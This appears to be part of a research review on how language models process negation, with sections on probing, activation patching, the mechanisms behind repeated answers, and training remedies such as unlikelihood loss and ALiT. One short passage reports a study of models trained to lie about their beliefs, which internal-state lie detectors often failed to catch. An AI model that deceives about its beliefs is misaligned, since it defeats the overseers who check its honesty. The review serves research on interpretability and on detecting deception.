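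In earlier layers, the two models differed. For OLMo 2, replacing only the states of the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. All later layers were those of the base model, so they could evidently use a well-represented negated statement. The same happened when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements in general, not only when it has to judge them. For Apertus, replacing the states of the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23% of the repair, while replacing those of the tokens after it transferred 96% at layer 10.

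"Represented but misread" therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2, where much of the problem lay in the representation of the statement itself. Patching shows where the two versions differ at a given layer, but not which computation caused the difference, because the tokens after a statement have already gathered information from it in earlier layers.

From about the middle of the network onward, both Gemma models also carried the repair in the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens transferred at most 19% of the repair in the 4-billion-parameter model and 45% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Laubrock originally excluded both from this analysis because their base models so rarely favoured either answer word, but later added them as an exception.

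Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and estimated about 2,300 in the data for Apertus. These examples may have taught the models to handle negated statements, but the counts alone cannot show this, and other tasks that require careful reading could have had the same effect.

The improvement also applies only to judging complete statements. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B ordered the negated city statements perfectly, but it repeated its original answer to about 42% of Yoon and colleagues' negated PopQA questions. In those questions, "not" can shift the model's scores without changing its answer.

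### Decoding, use and belief

A model does not necessarily use every property that a probe can read from its internal state. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed even when the property accounts for only a small share of the variation in the model's states.

An experiment by Marks and Tegmark shows that two probes can decode truth about equally well from a model's internal states, yet find directions that differ widely in their effect on its answers. They gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about Spanish words to label "TRUE" or "FALSE", and shifted its internal states along the directions their probes had found. On their scale, 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. They fitted probes to the affirmative city statements in two ways. Logistic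 regression, the standard method, produced a direction with an effect of 0.13, while the direction from the average false statement to the average true one had an effect of 0.77. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

Training on negated city statements as well raised the two effects to 0.33 and 0.85. A direction less mixed with association therefore had more influence on the model's labels. But the Spanish statements were all affirmative, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the same direction to judge negated statements.

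Laubrock tried a similar shift with negated statements, at the point where the model produces its answer. The shift moved the answers of the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus in the right direction, and by more than shifts in control directions did. In the base models, it had no larger effect than the controls. Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check, because the state at that point already largely determines the answer. The stitching and patching results are stronger evidence that fine-tuning changed what the answers depend on.

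*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists use as only one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. A probe that labels true negated statements false and false ones true has not found a coherent representation, even if it is accurate on affirmative statements. A probe that handles both kinds correctly may still have found something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark note that they cannot use their simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe.

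Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that relied on internal states did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

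## How models compute negation and where it fails

Probes can show that a model has combined a fact with "not", but not which parts of the model combined them or why the answer often stays the same. Two studies from 2026 looked for those parts. Zhou and colleagues examined base models as they completed sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is". Yoon and colleagues examined post-trained models as they answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Both found mechanisms that process negation correctly but often affect the output too weakly to change the answer. The two studies disagree about how these mechanisms work.

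### The parts of a model and how to test them

The models in both studies are transformers, as are BERT and GPT. Each layer of a transformer updates a token's list of numbers in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. Each of the layer's several attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the current token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to these weights. At the end of "What is the capital of Spain?", where the model forms its answer, a head may place much of its weight on "Spain". The second step is a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately using thousands of units called neurons.

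Both steps add their output to the token's list instead of replacing it. For a model with L layers, the final list h is therefore a sum:

h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L).

E is the token's initial list of numbers, and Aᵢ and Mᵢ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer i. The model rescales h and multiplies it by each word's weights to get that word's logit. Researchers can apply the same weights to a single term of the sum to see which words that component makes more or less probable. This method, the logit lens, shows a component's direct effect on the answer but not its influence on later layers.

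Activation patching, which Laubrock used to combine two versions of a model, can also combine two runs of one model on different prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal states. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one component's output with that component's saved output from the Louvre run. If "Paris" becomes more probable, that component carries information about the landmark.

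For negation, one prompt is affirmative and the other is its negated version. Suppose researchers run the model on "An animal that is not an amphibian is" but replace one component's output with its output from the affirmative prompt. If the model then answers "frog" again, that component carried part of the effect of "not". Heimersheim and Nanda caution that such results apply only to the kind of prompts tested. Also, when researchers disable one attention head, others can take over, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is.

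In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) had already used patching to trace negation in a much smaller model to a few attention heads in its middle layers. But disabling these heads had opposite effects on two sets of sentences.

### Why half right is not guessing

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions, generated another 81 with GPT-4, and phrased each one four ways, for 648 pairs of prompts. The six base models they tested preferred the true completion for only about half of the negated prompts, even though "not" almost always moved the logits in the right direction.

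Guessing between two words would also give an accuracy of about 50%, but it would not produce such consistent shifts or the early fall in OLMo 2's accuracy during training. Let g be the logit of "frog" minus the logit of "dog" after the affirmative prompt, and let s be the amount by which "not" reduces this difference. The difference after the negated prompt is g − s, so "dog" has the higher logit only if s is greater than g. If s is 3 for two questions, but g is 2 for one and 4 for the other, the model answers only the first correctly, even though "not" has the same effect on both. An accuracy near 50% means that s exceeds g for about half of the prompts.

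The choice of answer words explains little of the gap. A model might rank "dog" low only because it ranks another animal higher, so the researchers also averaged the logits of several right answers and of several wrong ones. With these averages, accuracy was 52.8 to 64.2% on negated prompts, still far below the 88.7 to 97.4% on affirmative ones.

The size of the shift is less certain because the affirmative prompts contain "indeed" where the negated ones contain "not". "Indeed" may make "frog" more probable, in which case s partly measures the effect of "indeed". An affirmative prompt with neither word would separate the two effects.

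### From "not" to an answer

The detailed analysis covers Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers. In early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the phrase it negates. Zhou and colleagues recorded the internal state at the last token of that phrase, such as "amphibian", and trained a simple classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. The classifier was almost always right by layer 4. The word "amphibian" is the same in both prompts, so attention must have brought the difference from elsewhere in the sentence. However, the classifier could have relied on "indeed" in the affirmative prompts rather than "not" in the negated ones.

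The information must then reach the final token. To find which layers move it there, the researchers restricted the final token's attention in a few layers at a time, letting it attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker that contains no information about the question. The models already placed 64 to 80% of their attention on these two tokens, so this should disturb them less than setting the attention output to zero.

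Switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced Llama's accuracy on negated prompts. Patching, which here meant replacing the attention output in middle layers with the output from the affirmative prompt, often changed the model's preferred answer from a correct one to a wrong one. Mistral also depended on its middle layers.

These layers could contribute in two ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animal names in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of the negated concept and raises the scores of words that fit it. For "not gas", the representation might resemble "solid".

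Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words the attention outputs promoted. They found "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for such words among the ten that attention promoted most in each of layers 10 to 18. In more than 80% of the examples, they found at least one word related to the negated concept. Among the ten words that attention demoted most, they found words related to the original concept in more than 30% of the examples, such as "Europeans" after "not in Europe". Both kinds of evidence were most frequent at layer 14, and the researchers concluded that models mainly use construction.

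The percentages support that ranking less strongly than they appear to. With nine layers and ten words from each, every example had 90 chances to contain a suitable word. The standard for a suitable word was also generous. The annotator was supposed to reject speculative links, but an example in the instructions counts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because something that remains has perhaps not decomposed. Far more words are incompatible with a concept than name it, so words that suggest construction are easier to find than words that suggest suppression.

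Attention might also promote these words by association, even without a negation, because "solid" often appears near "gas" and "America" near "Asia". The researchers do not report how often this happens with affirmative prompts. The switching-off test shows that attention around layer 14 matters for negation, but not whether it raises new answers or lowers old ones.

In later layers, MLPs turn the negated concept into specific answers. To study this step, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an internal state into a small number of features. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But they found clearly interpretable features for only 8 of the roughly 20 examples they inspected, so the evidence for this step is thin.

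### Late attention and the old answer

Switching off attention around layer 14 of Llama lowered accuracy on negated prompts, but switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried switching off attention from a given layer to the end of the network. The table shows the best result for each model, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Attention off from | Negated, full model | Negated, late attention off | Affirmative, full model |
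|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Layer 17 of 32 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 95.2 |
| Mistral | Layer 18 of 32 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 96.3 |
| OLMo 2 | Layer 21 of 32 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 96.3 |
| Gemma 2 | Layer 27 of 42 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Layer 23 of 28 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3 | Layer 28 of 36 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 91.8 |

All six models handled negated prompts better without some of their late attention heads. The researchers conclude that these heads act as a shortcut, promoting words that usually go with "amphibian" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Accuracy on affirmative prompts was close to normal without the heads, so the improvement did not come from damaging the models' knowledge of animals.

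The shortcut does not explain all the errors. Switching off late attention closed between 22 and 41% of the gap between negated and affirmative accuracy, and the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best layer for each model and to measure the result. But switching off whole layers may remove some useful attention heads, so a more selective method might do better.

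Applying the logit lens to intermediate states skips the later layers entirely, including their MLPs. This helped less than removing only the late attention, with Llama reaching 53.6% compared with 67.8%. The difference suggests that the late MLPs help with negation, as one would expect if they turn the constructed concept into an answer.

### Negated factual questions

Yoon and colleagues analysed mainly the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, numbered from 0 to 47. They began with 1,540 pairs on which the model had successfully changed its answer. To measure the effect of a patch, they used the difference between the log-probabilities of the new answer and the old one. If g is this difference, the effect is

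(g after "not" − g after the patch) / (g after "not" − g without "not").

Suppose g is −5 for the affirmative question, because the model favours "Madrid", and 3 for the negated one, because it favours "Paris". A patch that lowers g from 3 to 1 has an effect of (3 − 1) / (3 + 5), or 25%. An effect of 100% would lower g to −5, fully restoring the preference for "Madrid".

The word "not" affected the final token mostly through other words. Patching the direct path from "not" to the final token had an effect of only 1.3%. The path from "not" to words such as "the capital of", which indicate the kind of answer required, had an effect of 15.1% in layers 8 to 11. The path from those words to the final token had an effect of 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. This resembles the route in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, where "not" first reaches "amphibian".

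At the final token, negation changed the model's internal state in a similar way for very different questions. The researchers compared each change with the average change using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The mean similarity was 0.853 at layer 22. They call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted the average change from the state after a negated question, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

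The signal had less influence in other models. At layer 24, subtracting it restored the original answer in 41.8% of cases for Gemma 3 12B, up from 4.6% without the subtraction. For Qwen3.5 9B, the share rose only from 1.1% to 11.6%, and for Llama 3.1 8B it barely changed. Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama. A later test at layer 14, in which the researchers kept subtracting the signal while the model wrote its answer, had an effect of 21%. The same test on Qwen, at layer 16, had an effect of only 5%.

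### How Gemma replaces the old answer

Yoon and colleagues identified three changes in the layers after the negation signal. In one, some attention heads attended less to "Spain", the word that the answer depends on. This effect came from how much information the heads read from "Spain", and the information stored there mattered little. The researchers interpret this as weaker retrieval of "Madrid".

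Other heads attended more to words such as "the capital of". They supported many answers of the right kind without favoring a particular replacement, so the researchers suggest that these heads keep the answer within its category. But the roles overlap, because one of these heads, in layer 25, also helped suppress the original answer. Disabling it made that answer about four times as probable on average and the replacement less probable.

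The third change was in MLP neurons, which promoted particular replacements such as "Paris". These neurons tended to promote the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. This provides a mechanism for the models' habitual answers to negated questions.

A further experiment supported this division of labour. The researchers searched the model's internal state for directions that determine what kind of answer it gives, and for others that determine which answer of that kind it prefers. Negation changed the preference between cities but mostly kept the information that the answer should be a city. Across different questions about cities, negation tended to shift the preference towards the same city, the one the model most often named after "not".

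Patching showed that these components influence the answer. Restoring five heads to their outputs for the affirmative question had an effect of 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. Restoring 256 neurons had an effect of 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random ones. Restoring both sets had an effect of 35.2%, less than the sum of their separate effects, so their contributions overlap.

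The label "promotion" does not fully describe what the neurons do, because they shifted the model's preference from the original answer to the replacement mainly by making the original less probable. When the researchers doubled the changes that negation had caused in the neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 on average, which makes it almost 4,000 times less probable. The log-probability of the replacement also fell, by 1.06.

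### What differs when the model repeats itself

Yoon and colleagues used 400 factual questions to compare cases in which Gemma changed its answer when "not" was added with cases in which it repeated its answer. When Gemma changed its answer, for example, the share of one layer 31 head's attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% without "not" to 8.6% with it. When Gemma repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

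The head therefore responded to negation in both cases, but less strongly when the model failed. Question difficulty does not seem to explain this difference, because the difference also appeared among the 150 questions on which the model succeeded with some forms of negation and failed with others. On these questions, the head's attention to words such as "Spain" was 16.2% when the model failed and 8.5% when it succeeded.

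The researchers then tried to correct 606 failures by strengthening the changes they had found. The table shows the percentage of these failures in which each model still gave its original answer. Every model started at 100% because it was tested on its own failures.

| Model | Heads only | Neurons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
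| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 |

For Gemma 3 12B, the same procedure with random components left repetition at about 98%, so disturbing the model does not alone explain the fall to 57.6%. The fall shows that strengthening the existing mechanism can correct many failures.

Almost all of the improvement came from the neurons. To strengthen the effect of the heads, the researchers removed everything that five of them, including the one in layer 31, contributed from words such as "Spain". This corrected only about 5% of the failures, though it should have corrected most of them if the leftover attention had been the main cause. The layer 31 head's weaker response may mean that negation had too little effect overall, or other heads may have supplied the same information in place of these five.

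The test counts any different answer as a success, so a lower repetition rate does not mean that the new answers made sense. Doubling the neurons' changes had also made suitable replacements less probable in successful cases. More than half of the failures in all four models persisted under the strongest intervention.

The models repeated answers more often when they were confident of them, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that negation is too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. The extra support for confident answers must come from somewhere other than the heads they identified, because those heads did not contribute more to the original answer in the questions where the model later failed. In Gemma 3 4B they contributed less, and in the other three models there was no clear difference. Yoon and colleagues do not identify the source of the extra support.

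### Construction or suppression

The two accounts of failure overlap. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to separate late heads that promote the old answer, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to negation not limiting that answer's retrieval enough. A head that still attends to "Spain" after "not" and so promotes "Madrid" fits both descriptions. The best place to start switching off attention in Gemma 2 was also at nearly the same relative depth as the layer 31 head in Gemma 3 12B, which is about two thirds of the way through the model.

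The main disagreement is about how models process negation when they succeed. In Zhou and colleagues' account, the model represents the meaning of "not gas" and selects words that fit it. In Yoon and colleagues' account, the model makes the original answer less likely and a preferred replacement more likely, without adjusting the replacement to what the question excludes.

Differences between the prompts could account for much of this. "Not gas" names the excluded concept, which has obvious opposites, "solid" and "liquid". "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not mention Madrid, and no familiar concept covers every city except Madrid. A model therefore has less to construct and can easily substitute a habitual answer such as "Paris".

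Psychologists studying how people understand negation make a similar distinction between negations that leave one alternative and those that leave many. Capuano, Sorg and Kaup (2023), in *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation*, point out that a door that is not closed must be open, whereas something that is not a dog could be almost anything. *Can We Prepare to Negate?* describes a theory in which people immediately imagine a closed door when they read that a door is not open, but first imagine a red dress when they read that a dress was not red.

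If the same distinction matters for models, construction should be more common for gases than for amphibians. Zhou and colleagues' prompts include both kinds, so counting cases of construction separately for each would be a simple test.

The methods also favour different findings. Zhou and colleagues looked for suppression among the words that attention demotes after a negated prompt. A head that stops attending to "Spain" adds less to the score of "Madrid" but subtracts nothing from it, so this kind of suppression would not appear in their lists. Their patching method also kept the attention weights in other layers fixed, which excluded any effect that works by changing what later heads attend to. Yoon and colleagues found this kind of change. The 30% figure for suppression is therefore probably too low if suppression includes weaker retrieval.

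Yoon and colleagues could have missed construction because they searched for heads and neurons only after layer 24, in the second half of the network, while the evidence for construction in Llama was strongest before the midpoint. By layer 24, the negation signal itself might contain a constructed concept. The signal's similarity across questions suggests that most of it is general, but a cosine similarity of 0.853 still leaves about 27% of a change's squared length outside the shared direction, which is enough to hold information about the particular question.

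Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot reveal whether its effect would stay the same if another component changed. Adding up separately measured effects can therefore mislead, as the overlap between Gemma's heads and neurons confirms. The problem may often be small in practice. In their test of two connected heads in GPT-2 Small, changing the earlier head typically altered the later one's effect by less than 3%. Such interactions would not by themselves explain why one study found mainly construction and the other did not.

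The type of model is harder to rule out as an explanation. One study used base models and the other post-trained ones, and Laubrock's experiments showed that fine-tuning can change how the middle layers represent negated statements. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, in its base version in one and its post-trained version in the other. Strengthening the neurons worked about as well in the post-trained Llama as in Gemma 3 12B, so Yoon and colleagues' mechanism is not unique to Gemma. But neither study looked for both mechanisms in both versions of Llama. Until someone does, using both sets of prompts, the differences in prompts and methods are the most likely explanation, because each gives a specific reason for the results to diverge.

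### Is this unlike human processing?

Yoon and colleagues contrast their models, which suppress the original answer, with people, who they argue first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. This contrast relies on the two-step account of negation, but the evidence for that account is mixed, since readers can take "not" into account almost immediately in natural sentences.

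It also treats suppression as an alternative to the human process, though many psychologists consider it part of that process. *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* (Beltrán, Liu and de Vega, 2021) reviews experiments in which people read a sentence and then respond to a word from it. After reading that Maria bakes bread but no cookies, people respond more slowly to "cookies" than to "bread". In several of these experiments, the delay appears about a second after the sentence but not earlier, which suggests that people first think of the cookies and then suppress the idea. The review also describes studies that found no suppression, or no initial thought of the negated thing, so people do not seem to process every negation in the same way.

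Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tracked how people interpret negated adjectives over time in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. They had 78 people read phrases such as "not good" and move a mouse cursor to show the meaning on a scale from "bad" to "good". The cursor moved towards "good" between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. From 700 milliseconds it moved towards "bad", but on average it never went as far as it did for "bad" itself. Recordings of brain activity also suggested that negation weakens the representation of an adjective without turning it into its opposite.

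Zhou and colleagues cite this experiment as support for construction, but it fits suppression better. It also weakens Yoon and colleagues' contrast, because people too seem to suppress the original meaning, and may even promote likely replacements. Capuano and colleagues tested whether "There is no apple" makes people quicker to recognise "pear". The predicted effect narrowly missed statistical significance in their first experiment, and another indicated that the effect depends on how good the replacement is.

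The remaining contrast is that people may use the original answer to check the new one. This is plausible, but these experiments cannot confirm it because their sentences name the thing they negate. "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not name Madrid, and a person could answer "Tokyo" just from knowing that Tokyo is in Japan. A closer comparison would be to ask people such questions and measure how quickly they recognise the word "Madrid" before they answer. If they recognised it faster than the names of other Spanish cities, that would suggest they had recalled the answer they needed to exclude.

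## Training and prompting against repeated answers, 2021 to 2026

Most proposed causes of repeated answers suggest a remedy. If ordinary training never marks a completion as false, researchers can add a penalty for false completions. If models overlook "not", researchers can point it out in the prompt. If "not" shifts the scores too little, further training can increase the shift. A remedy that works is evidence for the cause it addresses, unless the improvement could have another explanation.

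### Penalising the original answer

Ordinary training text does not mark "dog" as wrong after "A beagle is not a type of". In 2021, Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT-base further with a loss that penalises such answers. They adapted it from unlikelihood training, a method for reducing repetition in generated text.

A program took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them and hid an important word, usually the object. BERT received the original sentence followed by the negated one, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational", with a blank at the end. If p is the probability BERT gives "soul" for the blank, the loss is

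−ln(1 − p).

The first loss was −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability BERT gave to the original answer after the sentence was negated. It is about 0.1 when p is 10% and 2.3 when p is 90%, so it penalised confident repetitions most. A second loss penalised BERT for changing its predictions on sentences without the added negation. BERT made five passes over 20,000 examples for each loss.

The table shows the percentage of negated LAMA questions for which BERT's top answer was the recorded answer to the original question. The middle column is a control in which BERT was trained only with the second loss.

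| Facts | Before training | Second loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.61 | 4.97 | 2.10 |
| ConceptNet | 2.24 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| T-REx | 21.42 | 21.77 | 11.86 |
| Google-RE | 3.76 | 3.99 | 1.10 |

The unlikelihood loss accounted for all of the improvement on T-REx and Google-RE, but more than half of the improvement on SQuAD and ConceptNet appeared without that loss. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, so BERT had not simply lost the facts.

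The unlikelihood loss reduced errors on T-REx only when BERT's input included the original sentence. Without that sentence, the error rate was 21.54%, about the same as before training. Many Wikipedia sentences describe things BERT could not infer, such as whether an unnamed man advocated improvements to a river, so penalizing "improvements" after "not" teaches it nothing general. When the input included the original sentence, BERT could learn that "not" excludes what the text has just stated. The LAMA questions include no such sentence, so BERT must have applied some of this to facts it had to recall. This supports the idea that a poor training signal was part of the problem.

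After this training, BERT still gave the recorded answer on T-REx about 40% as often with "not" as without it, down from 74%. The same training did not help BERT-large, whose error rate on T-REx rose from 22.97% to 23.49%. A learning rate ten times as high lowered the error rate to 20.86% but also reduced accuracy on the original questions.

Training sometimes changed the kind of answer the model gave. BERT-base had first answered "Paris" when asked where the writer Charles Nodier did not die. After training, its top three words were "vain", "error" and "doubt". "Charles Nodier did not die in vain" is good English but gives no information about where he died.

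### Low error rates that prove little

Rezaei and Blanco suspected that models see too few examples in which adding or removing a negation affects whether a text makes sense. They made such examples from pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences. For instance, "It didn't display any images" makes sense after "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" does not. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to tell the real second sentence from the reversed one.

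This training reduced RoBERTa-large's error rate on the negated T-REx questions from 14.32% to 0.38%, while its accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 15.5%. The results of a second training task cast doubt on whether this fixed the model's insensitivity to negation. In that task, the model saw only the first sentence and predicted whether the next one would contain a negation. The task doesn't show what a negation excludes, yet training on it lowered the error rate to 3.08%. Training on both tasks together lowered it to 0.78%, but accuracy on the original questions fell to 3.68%, so the model had fewer correct answers to repeat when the questions were negated.

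Rezaei and Blanco also tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that people had edited, sometimes changing what was negated. Answering at random lowers the error rate on negated LAMA but does not help on CondaQA, because a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly for every version of the passage. With the first task, the share of questions that met this standard rose from 2.4% to 17.6% for RoBERTa-base, but only from 29.6% to 34.0% for RoBERTa-large. The larger model gained much less than its near-perfect result on T-REx suggests.

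García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna to judge sentences true or false, using only negated sentences. It then judged about 96% of the negated test sentences correctly, but only 4.5% of the affirmative ones. It had apparently learned to answer "False" when the words in a sentence belonged together, with or without "not". Training on one of the dataset's 11 sentence patterns also failed to carry over to all the others.

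### Warnings in the prompt

A prompt does not change the model, so it can test whether a model can handle negation but overlooks it. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) added a warning or a persona to García-Ferrero and colleagues' true/false question. One warning told the model to pay attention to negation and listed words such as "not", "no" and "never". Another also mentioned "distractors", described as sentences that don't make sense. The personas told the model it was an expert in linguistics or negation.

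The prompts improved overall accuracy by up to 3.17 percentage points and accuracy on "distractor negation" by up to 25.14 points. Distractor negations are negated sentences with an unrelated word swapped in, and they are usually true, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies".

IBM's Granite 3.0 with 2 billion parameters had both of the largest improvements. The warning about distractors raised its overall accuracy from 57.77% to 60.94%. The list of negation words raised its accuracy on distractor negation from 7.22% to 32.36%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

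The list of negation words also seems to have made Granite worse at other sentences. Judging from García-Ferrero and colleagues' accuracy figures, sentences with distractor negation make up about 30% of the dataset. A 25-point improvement on those sentences should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 8 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 2.5, so accuracy on the remaining sentences must have fallen by 7 or 8 points. The warning may simply have made Granite answer "True" to more negated sentences, whether or not they were true.

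Other models benefited less. The warning about distractors raised the overall accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by 1.7 points, but the other three prompts lowered it. All four prompts lowered the accuracy of Qwen1.5 1.8B. Flan-T5 Base got 90.47% of the distractor negations right without any warning, but its overall accuracy was 50.75%, so it probably answered "True" to almost everything.

The order of the prompt mattered nearly as much as its content. Swapping the question and the warning about distractors changed the accuracy of Qwen1.5 1.8B from 53.01% to 50.64%, and that of the 7B version from 60.41% to 62.62%. Barreto and Jana link this instability to how models encode word positions, because two Flan-T5 models, which use a different method, hardly changed. But those models scored about 50% in either order, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

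Barreto and Jana also measured each model's attention to the last negation word in its input. Increasing this attention did not reliably improve accuracy, which suggests that too little attention was not the main problem. The list of negation words increased it in four of the five models, but only Granite became more accurate overall. The warning about distractors reduced it in all five, yet gave Granite and Qwen2.5 14B their best overall accuracy. Within each model family, models with more attention to negation were generally more accurate, but the researchers had only three models per family and call this result exploratory.

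These short warnings were much less effective than worked examples with written reasoning had been on NeQA, where two OpenAI models reached 98%.

### Enlarging the effect of "not"

If "not" moves a model's scores in the right direction but too weakly, training could strengthen this movement without teaching the model any new facts. Yoon and colleagues designed Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) to do so. Let z be the model's logits for the first token of its answer to the original question, and z′ its logits after the negated question. ALiT computes the target logits

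t = z + β(z′ − z), where β is at least 1.

With β = 1, the target matches the model's current response to the negated question. Larger values exaggerate the change that "not" causes. ALiT chooses β using the difference m between the two highest logits after the original question, which is large when the model is confident. It takes the smallest β at which some other token's logit exceeds the original answer's by at least m.

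Suppose a model considers only three answers to the question about the capital of Spain.

| Answer | Original question | Negated question | Target (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Paris | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Rome | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Madrid" leads "Paris" by 3 points at first, so m = 3. Adding "not" lowers "Madrid" by 1 and raises "Paris" by 1, which cuts the lead by 2, to 1 point. Putting "Paris" 3 points ahead requires a 6-point change from the original gap, so β = 6/2 = 3. The probability of "Madrid" is 94% after the original question, 71% after the negated one and 5% in the target. A more confident answer requires a stronger correction. If "Madrid" had started 2 points higher, at 11, and "not" had the same effect, m and β would both be 5.

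The model then trains to reproduce the target probabilities after the negated question. The full loss is

L = D(p′ ‖ q) + 4L₀.

Here p′ is the model's probability distribution after the negated question, q is the target distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and increases as they differ more. L₀ penalises changes to the model's predictions for the original question.

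ALiT depends on "not" already having some useful effect. If "not" brings no other answer closer to the original one, no β is large enough to reach the margin, and ALiT leaves the target at β = 1. ALiT also caps β at 20, so the target may fall short of the margin when "not" has a very weak effect.

### Four kinds of training compared

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 negated pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three other methods. Unlikelihood training penalised the original answer. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give a particular replacement, and preference training (DPO) taught it to prefer the replacement to the original. The replacements were chosen at random from Gemma's own answers to other questions of the same type. All four methods included the penalty on changes to the model's output on the original questions.

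Each cell in the table gives the percentage for new PopQA questions, then for the other five benchmarks. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that belong to the right category, such as cities. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer to negated questions of the same type.

| Training | Answer-change rate | Right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 46.9 | 99.7 / 96.6 | 90.9 / 80.1 |
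| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 86.5 / 76.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9 / 89.4 | 54.0 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 84.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 / 86.5 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 8.0 / 39.1 |
| Preference training | 100.0 / 99.2 | 42.8 / 52.6 | 73.6 / 83.7 |

ALiT has the lowest answer-change rate of the four methods, both on PopQA and elsewhere, and its advantage appears only in the other columns. Multiplying the first two figures in each row gives the share of negated questions on which the model changed its answer to one of the right kind. On PopQA, this share was 58% before training, 96% with ALiT, 54% with unlikelihood training and 43% with preference training. By this measure, unlikelihood and preference training made Gemma worse on the benchmark it was trained on, even though it almost never repeated an answer.

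The loss functions help explain these results. Unlikelihood training penalizes an answer without specifying a replacement, which is also how BERT came to answer "vain". Preference training includes a replacement, but it rewards only the difference between the replacement and the original answer. A model can increase this difference by making both less probable, as long as the original falls faster, and an unrelated word may then become the most probable answer.

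Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite problem. Its diversity of 8.0% on PopQA means that, on average, one answer made up 92% of the replies to a given type of question. The random replacements probably contributed. Nothing in a question indicated which replacement to expect, so Gemma could learn little more than a general ranking of cities or professions. Because the researchers always took the most probable token, Gemma gave the top-ranked answer nearly every time. Replacements chosen to suit each question might have worked better.

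None of the methods made performance on other tasks much worse. Gemma's average score on four tests of general ability was 78.0% before training, 77.7% after ALiT and at least 77.0% after every other method. Such tests would therefore not have revealed the nonsensical or repetitive answers to negated questions.

### Why changing the answer is not enough

A model that always answered "Lisbon" when asked what is not the capital of a country would have an answer-change rate of 99% across 100 countries including Portugal. The only sign of a problem in that score would be the model's wrong answer about Portugal.

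Yoon and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions whose original answer was also the model's habitual answer. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the answer-change rate on these questions from 34.2% to 18.8%, but raised it on all others from 53.2% to 94.8%. ALiT raised both rates, to 40.2% and 67.1% respectively. By these figures, the model still repeated most of its habitual answers when they were wrong.

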